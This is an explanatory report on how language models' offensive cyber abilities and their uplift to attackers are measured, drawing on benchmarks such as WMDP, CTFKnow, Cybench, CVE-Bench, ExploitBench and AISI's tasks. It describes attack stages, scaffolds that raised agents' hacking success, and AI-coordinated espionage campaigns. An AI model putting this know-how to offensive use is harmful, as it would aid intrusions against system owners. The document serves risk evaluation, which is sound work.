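# Language models and cyberattacks: how offensive knowledge is measured and how much it adds to an attacker's skill

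## Attack skill, attack knowledge and the meaning of uplift

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, steal from or disrupt a computer system without its owner's permission. Attackers range from hobbyists with downloaded tools to intelligence services with large budgets, and skill accounts for much of the difference in what they can do. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on a great deal of writing about computer security. They can explain how attacks work and write code for them, and since 2025 they have also been able to carry out attacks in tests. Governments and AI developers therefore want to know how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. This addition is usually called uplift, and much of the difficulty in measuring it lies in establishing what the attacker could do without the model.

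### The stages of an attack

An attack on a company's network usually takes many steps, which security researchers call an attack chain. The attacker first finds out who works at the company, which email addresses they use and which software can be reached from the internet. The attacker then looks for a weakness, such as a flaw in a program or an employee who will type a password into a fake log-in page. Exploiting the weakness gives the attacker a foothold, often on a single machine with an ordinary user's rights. From there the attacker tries to gain more privileges, such as an administrator's rights, and to move through the network to the machines that matter. The attacker can then carry out the goal of the attack, such as stealing files or encrypting them for ransom. Throughout, the attacker has to avoid detection by monitoring software.

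*Hacking with AI*, a report by Hamin and Scott (2024) for the Atlantic Council think tank, divides the work in roughly this way. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), uses an older seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin. However the stages are divided, an attacker has to get through every necessary one, so the chances of success at each stage multiply. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance at each of five stages and a 10% chance at the sixth. The whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time. Help that makes one of the easy stages certain raises this only to 6.6%, while help that brings the hard stage up to 50% raises it to almost 30%. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, therefore look for bottlenecks, the stages that have required the most time, money or expertise from attackers.

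The common vocabulary for describing cyberattacks comes from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE (2026) describes it as a knowledge base "grounded in real-world observations". A tactic in the catalogue is an aim, such as getting in or getting data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as a deceptive email written for one particular person. The main part of the current version, version 20, covers enterprise systems and has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Older papers refer to 14 tactics because they predate MITRE's split of "Defense Evasion" in two, as the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) explains.

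Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that real attackers skip tactics in the ATT&CK table, repeat them and use them in a different order from the one listed. The danger of an attack also depends on more than the number of techniques it uses. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, mapped 13,873 observations of malicious activity onto ATT&CK and gave its highest risk score to an espionage campaign that used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers did. That campaign stood out because an AI agent coordinated the steps, which ATT&CK had no entry for at the time. Version 20 has since added some AI-enabled techniques.

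### What was public and what was scarce

Before language models arrived, people could generally find out what a given attack technique was. MITRE gives ATT&CK away to everyone, including attackers, and much else was also free. Hamin and Scott note that scanners that probe a network for open ports and outdated software are widely accessible, and that beginners can practise on "wargames", websites built for people to break into.

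Carrying out an attack took more skill than learning how it worked. A written description assumes a system that behaves as described, but real systems have odd settings, different versions and defences that the description doesn't mention. When the code fails, the attacker has to work out whether the code is wrong, the idea is wrong or the target never had the weakness. Experienced people do this quickly because they have met the same failure before, while beginners tend to get stuck or carry on down a dead end. The stages that Rodriguez and colleagues identify as traditional barriers, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them, require a lot of this troubleshooting, and the search for one unknown flaw can take an expert months.

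A model that only recites facts adds little for a person with a search engine. Correct help with debugging adds more, because that skill is scarcer. In a very small experiment with a 2023 version of ChatGPT, Hamin and Scott found that beginners produced working code faster but were poorly equipped to notice when the model made something up. Models have improved a lot since then and make fewer such errors, but beginners are still the least able to catch them.

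### Facts, help and execution

A model can contribute to an attack in three distinct ways. It can supply facts about a technique. It can help a person carry the technique out, for example by reading an error message and proposing a correction. Or it can do the work itself, retrying when an attempt fails, after the person picks a target and a goal. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of this third kind of contribution. Low-skilled attackers used to depend on malicious code written by better programmers, but a model can now write and run such code on demand.

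Different tests measure different contributions a model can make to an attack. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Amazon's assessment of one of its own models, used public question sets to test theoretical competence and forty capture-the-flag challenges to test practical problem-solving. A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, is a security puzzle in which the player must find a hidden string, the "flag", in a deliberately weak system. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which a tester can attempt a whole attack.

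When a model does the work itself, it acts as an agent. It runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next step without a person at each turn. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), older security automation mostly followed a fixed workflow until somebody rewrote the rules. An agent instead revises its plan as results come in. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. A good scaffold can raise a model's score considerably, so a test result always measures the model and its scaffold together.

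### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with other available means. Attempting a task once affects a person's second attempt, so researchers who run human trials usually assign people at random to a group with the model or a group without it. The baseline is what the group without the model may use. For a realistic attacker, that means a search engine and ordinary hacking tools. Net uplift is what remains after refusals, monitoring and account bans take away some of the uplift.

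A weak baseline exaggerates how much a model helps. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that the group without the model should have the web, documentation and whatever else such people normally use. They also recommend testing the model alone. If it does as well alone as a person does with it, the person has contributed nothing beyond passing on its output, and the average score for assisted people wouldn't show this.

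Uplift trials differ in what the comparison group can use. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run such trials. Interviewees described some comparison groups that had only basic internet search and others that had access to human experts or alternative software. The reference point also changes over time. If evaluators compare each new model with last year's freely available one, each increase in uplift looks small even if the total increase is large, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem.

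The meaning of "uplift" is unsettled. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at the RAND research institute use the word for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Security Institute ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. The guidelines propose that every claim of uplift include the people and the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change and its uncertainty, what it is compared with, and the period.

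Developers' own safety rules can leave the size of the uplift undefined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites a threshold that a model crosses when it gives "material uplift", beyond public research or tools, to a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations. This wording specifies the attacker's skill and the baseline for comparison, but not how much uplift is material, which depends on the measure used.

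### Three ways to count the same gain

When the outcome is success or failure, researchers usually use one of three measures. The difference is one success rate minus the other, the ratio is one rate divided by the other, and the odds ratio is one group's odds (successes per failure) divided by the other's. A difference of 0 means no effect, as does a ratio or odds ratio of 1, according to *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of the standard handbook for medical reviews.

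Suppose that a trial gives the same model to beginners and to experienced people, with these invented results:

| | Beginners | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the model | 10% | 70% |
| Success with the model | 25% | 85% |
| Difference | 15 points | 15 points |
| Ratio | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Odds ratio | 3.0 | 2.4 |

The beginners' odds of success (successes to failures) rise from 1:9 to 1:3, an odds ratio of 3.0. The experienced group's odds rise from 7:3 to 17:3, an odds ratio of 2.4.

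The benefit from the model can be accurately described in three ways. In percentage points, both groups gain equally, since the success rate rises from 10% to 25% for beginners and from 70% to 85% for experienced people. Relative to where they started, beginners gain more, because their success rate becomes two and a half times as high while the experienced group's rises by about a fifth. Measured by failures, the experienced group gains more, because its failure rate halves, from 30% to 15%, while the beginners' falls by a sixth, from 90% to 75%.

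Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it is easy to understand and can be compared across tasks scored in different units. However, it has problems at both high and low success rates. They suggest 5 as an example of the smallest ratio a safety study should be able to detect, but a group that succeeds more than 20% of the time without the model can never reach it, because success stops at 100%. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability and a reason for the closest scrutiny. In a small study, an infinite ratio can occur by chance. If the true unaided success rate is 10%, a comparison group of twenty people will have no successes about one time in eight.

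The odds ratio has no such ceiling, and it leads to the same conclusion whether one counts successes or failures. Its weakness is that readers mistake it for the plain ratio. In a worked example from Cochrane (2022), the medical review organisation, 5 people in 65 have a headache, a risk of 0.077 and odds of 0.083, which are nearly the same. When 130 people in 165 are still awake, the risk is 0.79 but the odds are 3.71. An odds ratio is therefore a fair approximation of the plain ratio when success is rare, but misleading when success is common. Readers can calculate whichever measure they want if a study reports both success rates and the number of people in each group.

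### Success, speed, scale and the number of attackers

A model can matter without raising an attacker's success rate if it lets the same attacker finish in a day instead of a week, or go after a hundred targets instead of five. Rodriguez and colleagues call gains in skill "capability uplift" and gains in speed and scale "throughput uplift". Murray and colleagues, who build stage-by-stage risk models, distinguish the chance that an attack works, the number of attacks, and the ability to take on larger and better-defended victims. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, phishing attacks, which use deceptive messages, look the same as before, but criminals can mount them much more quickly and cheaply.

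*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial at RAND, gives completion rates in percentage points and also compares times among the people who finished. Comparing times this way can understate the gain in speed, because a model may enable weaker people to finish, and they will probably be slow. The trial also separates "onboarding" uplift, which gets a beginner started, from "execution" uplift across the whole task.

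The number of capable attackers depends on how many people are at each skill level. In a population of 10,000 beginners and 200 experienced attackers, the same 15-point gain from the invented trial above would add 1,500 successful beginners and 30 successful experts. Which increase is more harmful depends on what each group would attack. Hamin and Scott connect a wider pool of attackers with more ransomware and other opportunistic crime, and stronger experts with espionage and conflict between states.

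### Attacker tiers

Most descriptions of attackers range from novices, who have little or no security training, through increasingly competent criminals to state groups. Murray and colleagues use a five-step scale of "operational capacity" from Nevo and colleagues. OC1 covers amateur attempts, and OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Murray and colleagues' scenarios include data theft with purchased passwords at OC2, ransomware at OC3 and sabotage of infrastructure at OC4. The scale ranks operations rather than people, since a state agency can also run a cheap operation.

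Trials with volunteers use coarser labels, with no shared definition of them. Aguirre and colleagues compare "novices" with "technical participants"; Hamin and Scott's four less-skilled players included one with three years of coding experience. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) criticises evaluators for often leaving such assumptions unstated and proposes specifying six attributes in advance: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and the time available. The last few are easy to overlook because a questionnaire about skill may not distinguish a beginner with one free evening from one with six months and hired help.

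Models may also be making it harder to infer an attacker's tier from how sophisticated an attack looks. Investigators have long taken a sophisticated operation as a sign that a state is behind it. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which a lone hacktivist, loosely organised criminals and a state-aligned spy each ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic chose these as the most notable cases it had found, so they don't show how common such campaigns are.

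## Question tests of what models know about attacks

The simplest way to find out what a model knows about attacks is to ask it hundreds or thousands of questions, compare its answers with a key and report the percentage that are right. This kind of test needs no target system or volunteers, and anyone can repeat it on a new model, but it mostly measures whether the model can supply facts.

### Writing and scoring an exam

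WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a multiple-choice exam in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that Li, Pan and colleagues presented in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Academics and technical consultants wrote the four-option questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The 4,157 questions, 2,225 of them on cybersecurity, cost more than $200,000 to develop. Researchers now also use a version with 1,987 cybersecurity questions, which appears in *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models withhold dangerous knowledge.

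Li and colleagues divided an attack into four stages and wrote questions that an attacker might face at each. About two thirds of the questions (1,455) are about finding weaknesses and preparing attack code, while only 21 are about scouting a target. They concentrated on weaknesses and attack code because this is often the hardest part of an attack, and because unskilled people can use an exploit once somebody has packaged it.

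A public exam about attacks could teach attackers something, so the question writers asked about knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is close to it or forms one component of it. The team deleted questions that experts flagged as sensitive, and lawyers checked the publication against US export controls. Two more experts reviewed each biology and chemistry question. The cyber questions didn't get this extra review because most of the advisers' concerns were about biology and chemistry.

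A WMDP score is therefore a proxy for knowledge that the exam leaves out. Li and colleagues tested the proxy on 122 questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish, and models answered them about as accurately as the public ones. All 122 were biology questions, so there is no equivalent check for cybersecurity.

A program scores the exam by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and taking the most probable letter as the answer. Random guessing yields 25% on average. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 51.8% on the cyber questions, so by this formula it knew about 36% of the answers. The formula is rough because it ignores partial knowledge, such as when a model can rule out two options and has a 50% chance of guessing correctly between the others.

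Several other exams have used models to write their questions. CyberMetric has about 10,000 multiple-choice questions on general security. According to *RedSage* (2026), which describes a model specialised in security, an automated pipeline produced the questions from official standards, books and research papers, and human experts verified a subset of 500. CTIBench covers threat intelligence, meaning information about attackers and their methods. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, by Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), used 2,500 CTIBench questions, some on facts and others on relating one piece of evidence to another.

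Defenders also study most of the material in these tests, so a model that does well may simply be good at computer security. xAI's safety document *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) notes that purely offensive topics are far harder to identify in cybersecurity than in biology or chemistry.

### From half right to nine in ten

GPT-4 had the highest cyber score that Li and colleagues reported in 2024, at 51.8%. The two open-weight models they tested, Yi-34B and Zephyr-7B, scored 45.8% and 42.9%. Recent models score much higher, as the published results for Grok show. The table shows those results alongside three hands-on tests. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, CyberGym requires an agent to reproduce known software flaws, and CVE-Bench requires it to exploit real flaws in sealed-off copies of web applications.

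| Model | WMDP-Cyber | Cybench | CyberGym | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | 79% | 43% | – | – |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | 91% | 53% | – | – |
| Grok 4.5 (2026) | 83.2% | – | 79.0% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4.6 (2026) | 90.1% | – | 79.7% | 39.8% |

The later figures come from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which the company published under its new name, SpaceXAI. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, the exam score rose by seven points, while the CyberGym score barely changed. It is also unclear how impressive 91% is, because xAI gives a human score for comparison on the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP but not on the cyber part.

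Some of the other exams are saturated, meaning that models score too high for the exam to distinguish between them. *CyberCertBench* (2026), a study of professional certification questions, found that even small models get nearly all the easy and medium questions right on an 80-question version of CyberMetric and on the security part of MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Questions on security standards for industrial control systems were an exception. Larger models did barely better than small ones on the hardest of these, probably because the answers depend on the exact wording of specialised standards.

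Developers no longer rely on question tests to judge cyber risk. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 did not substantially increase the risk because its Cybench result was no better than those of other leading models. It did not use the model's 91% question-test score in that argument. For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI reports the WMDP-Cyber score in the chapter on biology and chemistry and devotes the cyber chapter to hands-on tests.

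### The same knowledge without the options

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found in 2025 that models answered about 70% of security questions correctly but succeeded only 20–40% of the time in contests where they had to attack opponents' systems and defend their own. They concluded that "exploitation knowledge is not the same as being able to exploit". *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), a survey of AI for police who respond to cyberattacks, still gives similar figures, although they describe models that are now more than a year old. The questions and the contests also differ in content and difficulty, so the gap between the percentages doesn't measure how much of a model's knowledge goes unused.

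CTFKnow makes a better comparison because it tests the same knowledge with both multiple-choice and open-answer questions. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, started from write-ups, the accounts that players publish of how they solved a challenge. They collected more than 10,000 and kept 1,084 that were detailed enough and did not depend on images. GPT-4 extracted up to two technical points from each write-up and turned each point into a question with four options. A DeepSeek model then removed points and questions that did not match the write-up, leaving 1,996 questions. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 323 and found slight inaccuracies in two. Removing the options gave another 1,996 questions with open answers, for a total of 3,992.

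GPT-4 Turbo graded the open answers, accepting only those that would have the same effect as the reference answer without any changes. GPT-4 Turbo also took the exam, so the team had a different model regrade its answers. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 52% to 55%, which suggests that it had not favoured its own answers.

| | With four options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 51% |
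| GPT-4 Turbo | 86% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79% | 35% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 79% | 30% |
| Five student players | 63% | 33% |

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the pattern is still informative. Lucky guesses account for little of the drop, since correcting for them with the formula above only lowers GPT-4o's score from 88% to about 84%. The students' score also fell by almost half, so some of the drop must come from the greater difficulty, for anyone, of producing an answer than recognising one. The gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3 was one point with answer options and 14 points without them, so the options hid a real difference between the models. GPT-4o answered nearly 80% of the open questions from the easiest challenges correctly, and about 45% of those from the hardest.

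In a live challenge, a player has to apply the answer to a running system. Ji and colleagues examined the logs of two earlier projects in which models had attempted such challenges, and found models failing even when they had identified the right technique. Many lacked a software library their program needed and could not fix the errors that came up while installing it. Others wrote a complete program but could not fix its bugs. In one cryptography puzzle, the model recognized that it had to factor a large number, but ran slow algorithms until time ran out instead of looking the number up in an online database.

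The team then built a scaffold that gave the model relevant notes from past write-ups and better tools, including interactive command lines. On a set of 100 fairly easy challenges, the number solved rose from 39 to 73. Both the notes and the tools contributed to the gain. The result shows that a model's score on live challenges in 2024 was well below what the same model could do with better software around it.

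### Eighty-five attacks with Llama 3

Meta ran one of the clearest early tests of whether a model could use its knowledge to carry out an attack. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 3 models control of a virtual machine equipped with hacking tools. The target was another virtual machine, a Windows server with known vulnerabilities. The model chose each command based on the results of earlier ones, and the task followed the main phases of a ransomware attack.

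In 85 runs, Llama 3 efficiently found the target's open ports and the services running on it, but failed to use this information to get in. It sometimes identified a vulnerability but then struggled to choose and apply a suitable technique. Every attempt to run an exploit failed, and the model showed no ability to keep access or do damage afterwards.

If each run is an independent attempt, a true success rate above about 3.5% is unlikely after 85 failures in a row. That limit applies only to this target and this basic set-up. Wan and colleagues did not ask the model to plan or reason step by step before acting, and they did not fine-tune it or give it reference material. They acknowledged that a skilled attacker who put in more effort might do better.

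### Why knowing was not enough, and what has changed

Part of the difficulty was choosing what to try. An exam question offers four answers, while an attacker facing a real server may have dozens of techniques to consider, most of which will fail. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviews two years of research on using models for authorised attacks that test a company's defences. In one 2024 project it describes, results improved sixfold when a planner directed several specialised agents. Reasoning models, which arrived later that year, work through a problem before answering and need less of this outside help.

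Models also lost track of what they had done. An attacker has to remember which machines respond, which passwords work and which ideas have already failed. PentestGPT, a 2023 project, found that models had enough ability to hack but forgot earlier findings and gave too much weight to recent ones, so its developers added a structured to-do list. A typical model could then take in 4,000 to 16,000 tokens (pieces of words) at once, which rose to 64,000 to 128,000 by 2024.

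Models' tool use and error handling have improved together. Since 2024, models have been able to call outside programs directly. Discussing a 2025 test on a realistic company network, Happe and Cito point to the models' ability to repair their own failed commands. The fit between model and scaffold still matters, and Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that it changed results by a factor of up to 2.6 in attack-and-defence contests.

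By 2026 these obstacles no longer held back the best systems as they had Llama 3. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran agents on 17 newly written challenges, and the best agent would have come second among the human teams. The strongest agents combined long-range planning with good interactive tools, but every scaffold did poorly with a weak model. Anthropic's Mythos has completed every task in Cybench, according to *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93% on CVE-Bench, as reported in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026).

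In mid-2025, Happe and Cito still saw reliability as a weakness. The same system, run twice against the same target, could find different vulnerabilities. In one case they cite, a researcher ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on part of the Linux kernel, and eight runs found a serious flaw that nobody had reported. That rate is enough for a researcher working offline, but an attacker inside somebody else's network has less freedom to repeat attempts because each one may set off an alarm.

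### What a low or high score can show

Li and colleagues argue that a model that does badly on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. This inference is reasonable for a chatbot working from memory but weaker for an agent, which can search the web during a task and look up what it didn't know on the test. The questions have also been fixed since 2024, so they can't cover flaws and techniques that people have discovered since then.

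A high score on a question test has never been strong evidence that a model is dangerous. Li and colleagues warned from the start that a model could know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a sequence of steps. Recent results support this. Grok 4.6 is within ten points of a perfect score on WMDP-Cyber, yet it is 53 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on CVE-Bench. Differences in how the tests were run may explain some of that gap, but WMDP-Cyber could not show a gap that large because no model can score more than ten points above Grok 4.6 on it.

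The comparison with a search engine matters even more for uplift. Every answer in CTFKnow comes from a write-up published on the web, and CyberMetric draws on standards, books and papers, so a model that repeats this material adds little except convenience. This objection applies less to WMDP, because nearly half of its cyber questions require reading program code or network traffic, which a beginner can't do with a search engine. A high score on these questions is evidence of some analytical skill, although only on small extracts and with the right answer among the listed options.

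Li and colleagues suggested giving a fuller evaluation to any model that scored above some threshold. That was sensible when models scored between 40% and 50%. Leading models now score around 90%, so a threshold anywhere in the old range would send all of them on to the fuller evaluation.

### Is a tailored answer worth more than a search?

A chatbot can still help a beginner when the facts it gives are already public, because searching takes time and requires knowing what to search for. A beginner who has never heard of a technique can't look it up by name, but can paste an error message into a chatbot and ask what it means. The reply addresses the beginner's own system rather than the one a web page's author was using.

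Happe and Cito give a reason to expect such help to be useful. They argue that much professional security testing consists of recognising familiar patterns, because companies use similar software and make similar mistakes. For example, more than 90% of the world's 1,000 largest companies manage their users' accounts with the same Microsoft product. Models have read many public walk-throughs of attacks on such systems, and they are good at matching a new case to a known one. Happe and Cito present this partly as speculation, drawing on one author's 13 years as a professional tester.

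How much a model's speed helps a beginner depends on how often its answers are wrong. If a beginner needs forty pieces of information, and each takes ten minutes to find by searching or one minute to get from a model, the model saves six hours. If four of the answers are wrong and each error takes an hour to discover, the model saves only two hours. A beginner who never discovers the errors may not finish.

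In the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, some participants with little or no relevant knowledge used an AI assistant to learn missing concepts quickly and solved challenges they could not otherwise have approached. Others wrote vague requests and kept asking until an answer looked right. Participants generally found the assistant's replies clear but often incomplete or hard to act on. In Meta's 2024 study with 62 volunteers, Llama 3 gave no statistically significant gain over a search engine.

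Tailored help may therefore be very useful to some attackers, but exam scores are a poor measure of how useful. In an exam, every model gets the same complete, well-worded question, and nobody has to act on the answer. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, an exam doesn't test whether a model would give a user the information in a helpful and timely way during an attack.

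## Tests of models working alone on single hacking tasks

In a hacking task, the agent has to carry out its answer on a target system, and it succeeds only if the answer works. Researchers mostly use either capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges or known flaws in real software that the agent must reproduce or exploit. Each task has one vulnerable system and one goal, so it tests a skill separately from the other steps of an attack.

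### How a test runs

The evaluator sets up a sandbox, a sealed-off group of virtual machines that includes the target and a machine for the agent to work from. The agent receives a description of the task and some tools, typically a command line and Python. The scaffold keeps the agent working until it succeeds, gives up or runs out of budget. In a CTF, a program checks whether the string the agent submits matches the flag. Tests on real software may have no flag, so the program may instead check whether the target has crashed or run the agent's code.

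A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators run each task several times. Some report the average success rate over all attempts. Others count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which can give much higher scores. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt has an average of 50%, but it has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts (1 − 0.5³). Counting any success suits an attacker who can practise offline, while the average suits one who gets a single try.

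The token budget normally covers everything the model reads and writes. A model rereads the record of its work at each step, so a long attempt can use millions of tokens, and the record can become too long for the model to read at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) therefore use "compaction", where the model summarises the older part of the record and then continues. Their cyber data come from 71 CTF tasks at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), with five attempts per task and a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a cap of that size cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

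### Public benchmarks

The best score on Cybench, the set of forty CTF challenges, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. These figures come from *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, a post by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Most models still scored below 25% in late 2024, and the steep rise came in the second half of 2025.

Cybench's difficulty depends partly on the rules. *CT0* (2026) describes giving models three attempts at each of 33 challenges, with up to 300 interactions and 245 minutes per attempt. GPT-5.5 solved 27 of the 33 and a model called alias3 solved 28, so the test could no longer separate the strongest systems. The researchers then switched to a version of Cybench that splits the forty challenges into 171 guided subtasks and allows one attempt at each on a small budget. The strongest model in their comparison scored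 56.1% on that version. Scores from the two versions count different things, and neither is the definitive Cybench score.

Tests on real software use flaws that somebody has already reported. The table gives the best 2026 results alongside those of a weaker model from the same year, to show roughly how well each test still distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones.

| Test | What the agent must do | Best result | Weaker model |
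|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve CTF challenges | 100% (Mythos) | 53% (Grok 4.20) |
| CyberGym | Reproduce known flaws | 83.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 79.0% (Grok 4.5) |
| CVE-Bench | Exploit known flaws in web applications | 93% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 35.2% (Grok 4.5) |
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into working attacks | about 70% (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5) | 24% (GLM-5.2) |

The best results other than Mythos's come from *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, which collects developers' published scores. It also lists GPT-5.6 Sol's ExploitGym scores, which were 25 with a two-hour limit and 35 with a six-hour limit. BountyBench, which *MobileCybench* (2026) cites, puts a dollar value on the work of attacking and defending agents.

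Of these tests, ExploitBench gives the most information about how far an attack gets. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 flaws, all more recent than 2023, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. An agent starts with a known flaw and earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the faulty code to running its own code on the target. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published a joint test with AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Kimi K3 scored 32% but did not reach the last stage on any of the flaws. The most capable models scored 76.2%, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. They reached the last stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, or about 49%, which is lower than their score because the score includes credit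 for earlier stages.

Agents have also found flaws that nobody had reported. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to vetted partners because of its offensive ability, and *Hephaestus* (2026) cites later reporting that the model found defects on a large scale in widely used software. GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting bugs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Irregular mentions that in 2025 the company XBOW reported its agent had reached first place on HackerOne, a platform where people report flaws to companies for rewards. These discoveries are valuable evidence because they can't come from memorised solutions. It is hard to calculate a success rate from them, though, because a list of discoveries leaves out the failed attempts and the hours that experts spent choosing targets and checking results.

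### The AI Security Institute's narrow tasks

AISI keeps its own tasks private, so models are less likely to have seen the solutions in training. It calls the set "narrow" because each task tests a specific skill, such as working out what a compiled program does, breaking weak encryption or attacking a website. The set had 95 tasks in spring 2026 and 96 in July. For comparisons with older models AISI uses 70 of them, divided into four levels as follows in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*:

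| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The labels are approximate, and AISI has not always defined them the same way. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) defined apprentice level as less than a year of experience. At that time, the best models completed about 50% of apprentice tasks, up from under 9% in late 2023.

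Progress on expert tasks began later and went faster. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises AISI's next comparison, in which GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the time, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%.

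The order of the top two models is uncertain because there are so few expert tasks. All four percentages match what 21 tasks with five attempts each would give, which would mean 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes out of 105. If so, GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by only three successes. Attempts at the same task also tend to succeed or fail together, so 105 attempts provide less information than 105 separate tasks would. The gap of 17 or more successes between the top two models and the others is much harder to attribute to luck.

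Gains in pass rate are also hard to compare across difficulty levels, such as a rise from 50% to 70% on expert tasks and a rise from 9% to 50% on apprentice tasks. AISI therefore also gives each task a length, the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

### How a time horizon works

A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, developed the method for software tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) time skilled people on each task and average the times of those who succeed. They then run the model about eight times on every task. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and the researchers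 fit a curve to that decline.

The curve is logistic, an S-shape that falls from near 100% for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones. If *t* is the length of the task, the model's odds of success are

odds = (*h*/*t*)ᵝ

where the fitting procedure chooses the values of *h* and β for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1 and the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula uses the ratio of *h* to *t* because the curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length: going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two.

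To find the 80% horizon, set the odds to 4, since 80% success means four successes for every failure. Solving for *t* gives

80% horizon = *h* ÷ 4^(1/β)

When β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to β between about 0.77 and 1.

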